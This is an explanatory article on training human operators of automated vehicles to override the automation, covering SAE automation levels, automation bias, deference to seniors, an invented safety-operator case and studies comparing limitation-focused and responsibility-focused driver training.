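# Training operators to override automated driving systems

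## What an operator has to do when the automation is wrong

An automated driving system, in the broad sense, steers a vehicle and controls its speed for sustained periods, whether or not a person has to watch it. Almost all of these systems still need a human operator, who may have to watch the road the whole time, take the wheel when alerted, or answer requests for guidance remotely. The systems make mistakes, some with a warning and some without, and an operator can respond wrongly by failing to intervene when the car does something dangerous or by taking over when it is driving safely. Training is an obvious remedy to try, but it is much less clear whether it makes operators more willing and more able to intervene at the right moment.

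### What each level asks of the person

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. People tend to read the numbers as a ranking of how clever the car is, a reading the standard rejects outright. A level says who does what. (SAE also reserves the phrase "automated driving system" for level 3 and up, a narrower use than the everyday one.)

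At level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and the driver must watch at all times. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarises this as "You drive, you monitor." SAE's term is "supervise", which includes watching, responding when the system does something inappropriate, and doing whatever it leaves out. A level 2 system can recognise and respond to only some of what happens on a road, so the driver routinely has to step in without being asked. The job is the same in cars that let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

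At level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver may look away. The driver must still respond to a takeover request, which is the system's signal to resume control. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal, and the time until it can no longer cope is called the time budget. SAE asks for "receptivity" from the driver, which it compares to becoming aware of a fire alarm without having monitored it.

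SAE also expects the level 3 user to act on some failures that produce no request. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over. The user is not expected to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. In these examples, the cue for taking over is physical. The system monitors its own driving, and the standard does not require the user to check whether the cameras have missed a lorry. On a plain reading, then, no one is assigned to catch the error if a level 3 system misjudges the road and gives no sign of it.

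A level 4 vehicle reaches a safe stop without help within its permitted conditions, so the person inside is a passenger. It may still prompt someone to drive, for instance where the motorway ends. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes being prompted to drive "to maintain safety" from being prompted to do so "to reach your destination", and only the second fits level 4. Passengers can sleep, and The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes one who dozed off on the way home from a party and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door.

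Level 4 cars can also make mistakes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining whether a software fix worked, after robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo reportedly kept passing stopped school buses illegally. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 vehicles. Their riders have no driving role and no duty to notice a school bus.

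Almost all automated driving systems on the market are level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). BMW is dropping its level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own from two models, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). Ford and General Motors plan level 3 cars for 2028. Much of the research nevertheless concerns takeover requests. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handing control back to the driver at level 3, which very few drivers have yet experienced on a road.

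### Three kinds of operator

Private drivers are the largest group of operators and the least prepared. Nobody selects them or watches them practise. TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) describes one system they use, Ford's BlueCruise, as a level 2 system that allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep their eyes on the road. It is available on many models for about $50 a month. *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) criticises the tacit assumption that passive training, such as a user manual, will be enough for cars that redefine what a driver does.

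A safety operator is someone employed to supervise an automated vehicle from inside it during testing or early service. Industry documents also use the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), from the industry consortium AVSC, uses both names for the same job. In a recent example, Volkswagen has started level 3 tests in Hefei, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers how to train test drivers who oversee prototypes of this kind.

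A car's automation level doesn't always show what its operator has to do, because it describes the product the maker intends to build. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 while a test driver supervises every metre, but that driver's job is much closer to a level 2 driver's than to a passenger's. The supervisor may also be outside the car. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the company's robotaxis in Austin ran with no safety monitor in the car; Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* mentions a report from the time that staff appeared to be watching from a second car behind.

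What remote operators can do varies. Waymo employs "fleet response agents", some of them in the Philippines. Its chief safety officer told a Senate committee in February 2026 that they "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles" (SFist, *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). An agent can suggest a path or a lane, and the car's own system then acts on the suggestion (SlashGear, *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*). SAE calls this remote assistance. Remote driving is a separate category, in which the remote person has authority to overrule the system's steering and braking. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at up to ten miles per hour, which is enough to move a stranded car out of a junction but little use for preventing a crash at speed. An agent who only answers the car's questions cannot help when the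 car misreads the road and does not ask.

### Answering, overriding and leaving alone

Three situations get lumped together under "taking over".

When an operator answers a takeover request, the system has already detected its own limit. The researcher can measure the response time from the signal to what Liang and colleagues call the first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake past 10% of its travel.

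An override is an intervention that the operator starts, unprompted, against what the system is doing. It becomes necessary when the system fails silently, meaning that it makes an error without giving a warning or takeover request. There is then no signal from which to time the operator's response, and the operator has to notice the problem unaided. A person who responds promptly to every alert may still be poor at this. A missed override is a failure to intervene when the system is wrong.

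Sometimes the system looks alarming but is coping, and the right response is to do nothing. A needless override can do real harm. A driver who brakes hard because the car is slowing for a queue slightly later than she would like may be hit by the van behind. Because of this danger, SAE's standard allows a level 4 system to delay handing over in a tight curve, or in a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. It also allows designers to prevent the user from taking over in an emergency "in order to reduce crash risk".

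A course that simply made operators take the wheel more often would reduce missed overrides but increase needless ones. A trainer who counted only missed overrides would judge the course a success.

### The steps of an override

An automated driving system can fail to slow for stopped traffic. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, documents two collisions in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. In San Antonio, on the night of 24 February 2024, the Ford struck a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of an interstate and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford hit it at 74 mph, according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*, and neither the Ford's driver nor its system braked or steered away before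 the impact. A car at that speed covers about 33 metres every second, so hesitating at any of the steps below quickly reduces the distance left to brake or steer.

The driver first has to look ahead. In San Antonio the driver was looking at the car's infotainment display just before impact, so the later steps had little chance of happening. Looking ahead takes no special skill, but the driver has to stay willing to do it through weeks in which the car has braked for every queue. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known failure rate warrants, so a driver who glances only now and then at a system that hardly ever fails may be behaving sensibly. A level 2 driver does not have that option, having agreed to watch throughout.

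Next the driver has to notice that the vehicle ahead is not moving, which can be hard. This depends on ability, including eyesight, experience and a feel for closing speed. Newsday reports that another motorist, who avoided the Honda, told investigators that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working. At least one driver therefore noticed the car in time, but the comparison proves little without that driver's speed and distance.

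An operator who sees a stopped car must then suspect that the system will not brake, a step that ordinary driving does not involve. This takes ability, because the operator has to know what the system cannot detect, and willingness to trust their own eyes when the dashboard shows no warning. Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as letting the car continue towards stopped traffic because no alarm has sounded. It also leads to commission errors, in which a person follows a system's wrong action or advice, such as going along with a lane change into an occupied lane.

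A driver who doubts the automation still has to decide whether to brake. If the driver waits one more second to see whether the car brakes by itself, it travels another 33 metres, but braking at once may turn out to be needless. Whether the driver acts depends mostly on willingness. A private driver may not want to look jumpy in front of passengers. A safety operator may have a supervisor who wants an uninterrupted test run. This can lead to deference between people, which means holding back a doubt or an action because another person has rank, expertise or power over one's job.

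To act on the controls, the driver also needs the ability to get foot to pedal and hands to wheel in the right order and with the right force. Level 2 and level 3 systems should give up control as soon as the driver asks.

After overriding the automation, the operator still has to drive, which is easy to forget because "override" sounds like the final step. For example, the car may be moving fast toward a stationary obstacle with traffic behind it, and the operator may not know whether the next lane is free. According to the foreword to the report by Shaw and colleagues, pilots know that the less often they expect to do a task, the more they need to train for it.

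The steps do not always happen in this order. A driver who already doubts the system looks at the road more, and one who dreads having to steer out of danger may put off deciding.

### Where training might help

When the automation issues a takeover request, the operator doesn't have to look for the problem, notice it or doubt the automation unprompted. The operator still has some deciding to do, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, a risk that Liang and colleagues note from earlier work. But the remaining task is mostly to act and drive. A handover drill, meaning repeated practice of a fixed sequence for taking control from the automation, therefore trains these last steps, and good results from one are little evidence that an operator can handle silent failures, in which the automation issues no request.

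Other kinds of training target the steps before the operator takes control. Lessons on what the system cannot detect give drivers reasons to doubt it. Failure exposure, in which trainees experience the automation failing, is meant to make that doubt come readily. Crew resource management (CRM), which began in aviation, trains teams to speak up, cross-check, share workload and make decisions together. It is relevant to the decision to act, most plausibly for safety operators and remote staff, who have colleagues, unlike a private driver alone in a car.

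Professional drivers do not necessarily see a need for special training for automated cars. Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and expert instructors, who could not name any specific new operational skill that these cars would demand and thought existing skills would probably be enough. NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both Ford crashes, but the recommendations listed in its announcement do not include driver training. They concern performance standards, crash data, better monitoring of drivers and changes to BlueCruise. Training seems unlikely to have prevented the second crash, in Philadelphia, which NTSB attributed to a driver impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* quotes Ford as saying that its systems "do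 not replace the driver’s attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle".

If the driver's attention and judgment are the safeguard, it matters whether training can improve them. Can it change what an operator does at each of these steps, in a real vehicle, months after the course, without making operators take over when the automation is handling the situation correctly?

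## Why operators fail to override: automation bias and deference between people

Operators can miss an override because of automation bias or because they defer to another person. An operator with automation bias doesn't suspect that the car is wrong, while one who defers does suspect it but keeps quiet. Both look the same on a recording, since the operator's hands stay still in either case. The trainer has to find out which one happened, because a course on speaking up won't help someone who noticed nothing, and a lecture on what cameras miss does little for someone who spotted the problem and didn't say so.

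### Errors that come with the aid

The best evidence that automation itself causes misses comes from a desktop computer experiment described in *Automation*, a late-1990s report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka. She gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task. They had to keep a moving circle centred with a joystick, press one button whenever their marker on a map passed a waypoint, and press another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, contained 100 such events. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss things or give bad advice, but that the map and gauges were always right.

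The aid announced nothing on six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events on the same display, so ordinary carelessness cannot explain the gap. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none.

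On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, so too high an opinion of it does not explain why they relied on the aid instead of watching for events themselves. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its directives were correct, but the students estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%. They therefore believed that it failed about three times as often as it did. Training that only corrected their estimates would have raised their opinion of the aid.

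Skitka did find a link between opinion and behaviour across individual students. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). One sentence in her text reverses this, but her table of correlations is clear. Doubts about the aid may have led students to follow it less, or checking the gauges may have led them to doubt it, since students who checked would have caught more of its mistakes than those who didn't.

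Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. (Skitka's discussion gives their accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but her reported mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%.) Her task counted every event equally, but on a road, missing one lorry can matter more than many smooth lane changes, so an aid could raise a driver's average and still leave the driver worse off.

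The students also faced an event about every 40 seconds, and the aid got one in eight wrong. A level 2 driver may go weeks without seeing a serious failure. That should make it even harder to keep checking the system, but we can't tell from Skitka's numbers how much harder.

Later work also finds that people tend to defer to automation, though not always. In a 2023 experiment, *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people judged threats with the help of an aid that was right 87% of the time. They agreed with it on 87% of all trials and on 71% of the trials where it was wrong, so some of them were evidently catching some of its mistakes. Explaining the aid's reasoning raised their trust rating from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but did not change how often they agreed with its errors. A trainer who evaluates a course by asking people how much they trust the car may therefore learn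 very little about how they will act in it.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A student who follows a wrong directive may never have glanced at the gauge, in which case training has to get her to look. Or she may have seen that the gauge contradicted the directive and decided that the computer knew better. Training then has to change how she weighs evidence, which Skitka thought might be close to impossible.

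To separate these possibilities, Skitka wrote three scenarios that told students what the computer and the gauges showed and how often each was right, so they didn't have to look for the information themselves. In one, 70 students imagined themselves as airline pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied how often each source was right (90%, 80% or 50% of the time) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

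Skitka gave students +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, and the average was 0.01. Students followed whichever source was more reliable, regardless of how far away the airport was, and did not significantly favor either when the two were equally reliable. Results were similar in the other scenarios. The average was −0.01 for 69 students who imagined driving home late at night when the car's computer and gauges disagreed about the engine, and 0.04 for 61 students who imagined running a nuclear reactor.

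Skitka concluded that people follow wrong directives mainly because they do not check, and that they do not hold a settled belief that computers know best. This is encouraging for trainers, but she reached it by elimination. Nobody tracked the students' eyes during the flying task to see whether they had looked at the gauges. The scenarios also removed most of what makes an override hard, since the students had no time limit and were given each source's reliability as a percentage. A driver who thinks she sees a stationary car does not know how often her eyes are right at that distance. The averages also hide some people's real preferences. In the airline scenario, scores clustered on either side of zero, with one group favouring the computer and another the gauges.

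The car and reactor scenarios also showed a preference for action over inaction. In the car scenario, half of the students saw normal gauges and a computer message urging them to stop, while the other half saw worrying gauges and a computer report of no fault. In a safe neighbourhood, both groups leaned towards stopping, even when only the less reliable source indicated a problem. This preference disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood, where stopping was itself risky. Students in the reactor scenario leaned towards shutting down, and did so much more strongly when continuing might release radioactivity.

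If that holds outside a questionnaire, an operator who has seen the hazard, doubts the car and can brake with little downside will probably brake. If she still doesn't, it makes sense to ask what downside she saw in braking, such as traffic close behind or a manager in the passenger seat. The same tendency could also add to needless overrides.

### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated these as separate subjects, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both.

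Their account starts with an operator who has more tasks than she can attend to at once. Automation handles one of them and is nearly always right, so she seldom learns anything by checking it, while a manual task goes wrong within seconds if she neglects it. Her attention therefore shifts to the manual task. Usually nothing bad happens, and checking the automation seems even less worthwhile the next time. When the automation finally fails, she may look straight at the evidence without taking it in. On this account, omission errors and commission errors have a similar origin in attention that has shifted elsewhere.

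Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where people had several tasks competing for their attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Working in teams did not reliably protect people from automation bias either, and in another of Skitka's experiments, a second student at the controls made no difference. Parasuraman and Manzey also claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, but studies of failure exposure are better suited to testing that.

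Skitka's data only partly fit this account. If the aid had freed attention from the gauges, students using it should have tracked the circle with the joystick better than students without it, but they did not. They also found the work no easier. Perhaps reading the aid's messages used up the attention they saved, or perhaps they simply watched less.

A level 2 car on a motorway takes over most of the manual work that is supposed to compete for the driver's attention, but drivers bring other tasks of their own. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recounts that Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the company's level 2 Autopilot in 2016 and reported missing his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He conceded in the same message that this was not a recommended use. A lesson on the driver's responsibilities would be an odd remedy, since he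 plainly knew what they were.

### Keeping a doubt to oneself

Better attention does not help an operator who has seen the situation and has doubts about it but says nothing out of deference to someone else in the vehicle.

The standard example is the collision at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife on 27 March 1977, when a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The collision killed 583 people. The KLM captain was the airline's senior 747 instructor and had recently examined his first officer on the aircraft. He opened the throttles once before the flight had clearance to leave. The first officer objected, and the captain stopped and told him to ask for clearance.

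The controller then read out the route to follow after take-off, which is not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading it back, the captain released the brakes. This time the first officer did not object. He told the tower "we are now at take-off", and the controller took him to mean that the aircraft was waiting in position. The flight engineer had heard the Pan American crew on the radio and asked whether their aircraft was still on the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it was clear. Neither the first officer nor the flight engineer questioned this again, and the two aircraft collided less than twenty seconds later.

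A question is a very soft way to tell a captain to stop. The speaker loses little if he is wrong, but the captain can answer and carry on, as this one did. The captain would have found it much harder to dismiss "stop, the runway may not be clear" with a yes.

People usually attribute the Tenerife accident to rank, but fog, radio transmissions that blocked each other out and a crew running short of legal working hours also contributed. The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's prestige made so large an error hard for his colleagues to imagine. If so, they may have stayed silent because they believed him rather than because they were afraid to contradict him.

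Researchers can study deference more closely in hospital simulations, where they can script the senior person's mistake and interview everyone afterwards. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians worked with a supervising doctor who made a decision that endangered a mother and her baby. The trainees relied on three ways of talking, the mildest of which was to report clinical information and leave the supervisor to draw the conclusion. Another was to arrange the facts in a way that might sway the supervisor. A safety operator does much the same when she says "that van's quite close" but does not touch the brake.

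People may hint at a problem instead of openly challenging a leader for reasons other than fear. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a 2024 simulation, also found junior staff reluctant to challenge a leader openly, but the main reason they gave was that the patient was awake and could hear them, and they did not want to cause alarm. A safety operator with members of the public in the back seat could easily feel the same way about braking hard.

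Junior staff speak up about some problems more readily than others. According to *Conflict in intensive care units*, a 2026 review, 71% of trainees would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour. The review describes silence as a response to circumstances, including whether speaking up seems likely to work, and mentions junior staff who went quiet after a reprimand. The share who would raise a safety threat may be lower in a vehicle, because a trainee on a ward can usually take a minute to be sure that a threat is real, whereas a safety operator has to challenge someone while still partly in doubt.

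Obedience experiments separate deference from failure to notice a problem, because the apparent victim makes the harm obvious. In Stanley Milgram's studies of the 1960s, an experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum voltage. How far participants went depended partly on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and on how far he was from them. The effect has not faded with time. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a milder version with ten switches, and 36 of the 40 people in the condition closest to Milgram's pressed them all.

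No one in those experiments was driving, and the experimenter directly ordered participants to continue, whereas a test manager rarely says "do not brake". But the finding about distance suggests a useful check, since a trainer can take the senior person out of the vehicle and change nothing else.

### A colleague and a machine compared

People treat machines like colleagues only up to a point, so the same course may not fully address both automation bias and deference between people.

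Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, ran two simulated process-control experiments in which operators could hand tasks to a partner, either a person or an automatic controller. Operators handed over more when they trusted the partner more, though the link was weaker with a person. In the second experiment, what operators handed to a human partner depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared to that partner. This had no such importance when the partner was automatic. A driver alone in a car may brake late for many reasons, but social deference to the car is not one of them.

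Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, reviewed the wider literature and likewise found that people trust other people and technology for mostly different reasons. A colleague, unlike an automated system, can be well or ill disposed towards you, and can notice your doubt and resent it. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness* treats this asymmetry as central to the difference, and also finds that the less people trust automation, the sooner they step in.

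People may also lose trust in automation faster than in other people. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* describes forecasting experiments in which people lost trust in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistakes. Other experiments conflict with this, so it is a tendency at best. Where it holds, a driver who has seen her car fail may start overriding it needlessly, while a junior operator who has seen a manager misjudge situations may keep deferring to him.

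PsyPost describes an experiment by Rémi Sanchez and colleagues in which people did a perceptual task with a partner presented either as another person or as a machine trained to do the task equally well. People were less confident when they believed the partner was a machine, even when they were right. That could matter to a driver who sees a stopped car ahead but no warning on the dashboard, though a laboratory judgment with nothing at stake is very different from driving on a motorway.

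### Where the two causes meet

Some failures involve both automation bias and deference. In Skitka's flying task, students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). Handing responsibility to an aid is much like leaving a decision to the captain. However, the students answered the questionnaire after the task, and those who had relied on the aid throughout may well have agreed because the phrase was a convenient description of what they had done.

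People can also treat a machine as if it held a position of authority. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li, Allen and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people through a building, and the researchers then set off smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly only minutes earlier. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the paper offers several possible explanations, not all of which involve trust. Participants may have sensed no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. Politeness and a wish to please the experimenter are much closer to deference between people than to automation bias. Only a mistake by the robot during the emergency itself stopped people from following it, and even then a few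 went with it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

People may show such manners toward machines other than robots. *How and why humans trust* describes people applying social rules to computers even though they know computers are not people. They might do this more with a car that talks or has a name than with a warning light.

Overriding a machine can also mean contradicting powerful people. Kahn and colleagues cite the UK Post Office, which prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because a faulty accounting system showed money missing from their branches. They classify the case as automation bias, which describes the managers who believed the system but not a sub-postmaster who knew the figures were wrong and had to say so to the organisation accusing her. A safety operator who overrides a prototype contradicts the engineers who built it, and her employer may count her interventions,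 so she might defer to these people even when she is alone in the car.

### Working out which it was

The table lists what a trainer can look for. The last row covers operators who see the danger and decide to act but then fumble the controls, which is neither automation bias nor deference.

| Cause | Visible sign | Test question | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: the operator did not look | Eyes away from the hazard; no movement until an alarm or an impact | Could she have described the road ahead a second earlier? | Practice in checking; failure exposure; fewer competing tasks |
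| Automation bias: the operator looked and assumed that the car would cope | Eyes on the hazard, hands and feet relaxed, surprise afterwards | What did she expect the car to do, and why? | Lessons on what the system cannot detect; failure exposure |
| Deference between people | A hint, a question or a glance at a colleague; hands hovering near the wheel | Would she have acted on the same view with nobody to answer to? | CRM, with the senior person taking part |
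| Both together | A doubt that vanishes when someone vouches for the system | Does it matter who vouches for it, or only what they say? | CRM and lessons on limits; a firm rule that the operator decides |
| Lack of skill | A prompt reaction that is clumsy or too weak | Can she do it smoothly on a signal? | Handover drill |

Training should include the senior person, because seniors also contribute to juniors' silence. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, another simulation study with obstetricians, criticises earlier research for focusing almost entirely on making subordinates braver, and examines how leaders encourage or discourage challenges.

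None of the signs is conclusive about whether automation bias or deference kept an operator from overriding. Gaze recordings show where she looked but not what she took in. Interviews are less reliable still, because an operator who has just hit something may misremember without realising it, or may find "I thought it would stop" easier to admit than "I didn't like to say". It is safer to change one circumstance at a time and see whether her behaviour changes.

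Take an invented case. Dana is a safety operator in a level 4 prototype, which is travelling at 30 mph with her manager in the passenger seat. Road workers have closed the lane ahead with cones. The car shows a clear path on its display, issues no takeover request and keeps going. Dana brakes half a second before the first cone, and the car knocks over several of them. Nobody is hurt. The recording gives the following times before impact:

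- At seven seconds the cones come into view, and Dana is entering a note on a tablet.
- At five seconds she looks up at the road.
- At four seconds she asks, "Are those cones in our lane?"
- At three seconds her manager replies, "It handled them fine yesterday." Her hand closes on the wheel, and she does nothing more until she brakes.

Dana looked at the tablet for two seconds, a plain case of a manual task drawing attention away from the road. This reduced her margin, but she still had room to stop. When she looked up, the car was about 67 metres from the cones, and at 30 mph a car can stop in roughly 23 metres, including the driver's reaction time. She had also noticed the cones by the four-second mark, since she asked about them.

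It is less certain that she doubted the car, because her question might have been idle curiosity, but her hand on the wheel suggests that she did. Before showing her the recording, the trainer asks her in private what she expected the car to do. She says she did not think it had detected the cones. If that is true, another lesson on the limits of its cameras would cover what she had already worked out.

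She lost most of the time making the decision. Three and a half seconds passed between her question and the brake, and the manager replied in the middle of that interval. His reply gave her some evidence that the car could cope with cones, since it had apparently done so the day before. It also came from the person who writes her appraisal. No one can tell from the recording alone whether the evidence or his position held her back.

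So the trainer puts her in a simulator with similar lane closures, on different days and in mixed order. On some runs she is alone. On others the manager or a new trainee makes the same remark, or it appears on the dashboard. The simulated car handles some of the closures properly, so she cannot pass by braking at every cone. If she waits on every kind of run when the car is failing, the trainer should suspect automation bias. If she brakes in time when alone but waits after the remark, whatever its source, she is giving yesterday's success too much weight, and the trainer can teach her why it proves so little. If she waits only after the manager's remark, deference is the most likely explanation. It is not certain, because a few runs by one person are weak evidence, and after the collision she will be watching cones more closely than she used to.

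Dana braked late but firmly, and the car stayed straight, so a handover drill would add nothing. The trainer moves the note-taking to the manager and books a crew resource management (CRM) session for them both. The manager has to attend because his conversation with Dana delayed her braking.

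## Teaching the system's limits and the driver's responsibility

Dana did not need to be taught what her car's cameras miss, but many private drivers do. The cheapest way to train them is to tell them, through a manual, a tutorial, slides or a short briefing. These cost little to copy and need no simulator. Most owners of level 2 cars get very little even of this. They learn by trial and error on the road, or from brochures and the manual, and only a minority get any instruction from a dealer.

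Limitation-focused training describes situations that the system can't handle, such as faded lane markings or a stopped lorry. Drivers then have to remember these situations and recognise them on the road. Responsibility-focused training tells drivers to watch the road and be ready to act at all times, however good the system seems. Drivers who receive only this training don't have to remember a list of situations, but they also get less help in recognising dangerous ones.

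### Limits compared with responsibility

Most existing courses teach drivers the system's limits. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, doubted that this suits most drivers, partly because there are so many limits to learn and remember. She surveyed North American drivers about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, which helps with steering. Among drivers who had used such systems, knowing more about the systems made no significant difference to how much they trusted or planned to rely on them.

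She then made a video for each approach and compared the two online. Participants watched dashcam clips, only some of which called for a takeover. With both kinds of clip, researchers can measure sensitivity (how well people tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones) separately from bias (their general tendency to take over or leave the car alone). They usually compute sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of dangerous clips in which the person would take over, F is the same share for harmless clips, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

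Suppose a driver takes over in 80% of the dangerous clips and 30% of the harmless ones before a course, which gives a d′ of 1.37. After the course, she takes over in 95% of the dangerous clips and 60% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.39. She now misses far fewer dangers, but mostly because she has become more willing to take over in any clip, and she is hardly better at telling dangerous clips from harmless ones.

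DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, reported no difference between the two videos in what people knew or how much they intended to rely on the systems. Both videos lowered trust in scenarios where the systems might not work, which is what a trainer would want. The few significant differences were unfavorable to the limits video.

Interviews also suggested that the limits video could discourage people from using the systems, at least if they had never tried them. It's not clear how bad this is. A driver who leaves the automation off can't fail to override it, but she also gives up whatever protection it offers. The video could also deter cautious drivers and leave the systems to people who worry less. Carmakers have a simpler objection, which is that the video could reduce sales.

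DeGuzman and Donmez got the clearer result in a driving simulator experiment, published as *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). Participants watched one of the videos or received no training. All of them had a distracting second task and a monitoring system that reminded them to look back at the road. Drivers who had watched the responsibility video took fewer long glances at the task and took over sooner when a potential conflict developed. The limits video did not bring these benefits. Although the responsibility video's message was general, its benefits were larger for events that the training had covered.

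We can only guess why teaching drivers about their responsibility should work better than teaching them the system's limits. One possible explanation is that the two lessons affect different steps of an override. Knowing that the car may not detect a stopped lorry helps only a driver who is already looking at the lorry, while a reminder of her responsibility may get her to look up. The reminder isn't enough by itself, though, as the Tesla president's missed exits showed.

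### Slides that ask for an answer

A course can also ask trainees to decide when to take over and tell them when they are wrong. Ebadi and Roberts (2020), in *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, built one in PowerPoint for drivers of level 2 cars. The trainee sees a road from the driver's seat in seven two-second snapshots and clicks a button if she thinks she should take over. Seven of the 14 scenes, including a roadworks site and a cyclist crossing the street, go beyond what the system can handle. The other seven need no action. If she misses a takeover, a message explains why she needed to take over, and she has up to three attempts to get it right.

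Ebadi and Roberts recruited 36 people around the University of Massachusetts Amherst, with an average age of about 22, and assigned them at random to three groups. One group took the slide course. Another read the relevant parts of an owner's manual, knowing a quiz would follow. The third took a placebo course on unrelated features such as parking sensors. Everyone then drove through ten scenes in a simulator, seven of which required a takeover. Drivers from the slide course took over successfully 91.71% of the time, compared with 27% for the manual group and 23.71% for the placebo group.

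The manual had almost no effect, even though drivers received only the relevant pages and drove soon after reading them. Owners who leaf through the whole manual are less likely to benefit. Ebadi and Roberts cite two earlier experiments with similar results. Forster and colleagues (2019) found that an interactive tutorial gave drivers a more accurate understanding of a lane-keeping system than the owner's manual did, and Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) found manuals insufficient. Manuals help more with slower decisions. In a simulator experiment on level 4 cars, drivers who had read a manual made better choices about when to switch on the automation than drivers with no training.

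An increase from about a quarter to over nine-tenths is suspiciously large for a set of slides, and some of it is explained by the test scenes, which came from the same categories as the training scenes. The descriptions of the roadworks and of an oversized truck are identical in both lists. In two of the test scenes, a parked truck or a row of buildings hid a pedestrian, so drivers were supposed to take over before anything had visibly gone wrong. The slides had taught trainees to take over in such scenes. The other drivers may have been watching just as carefully without knowing that the experimenters wanted them to take over so early.

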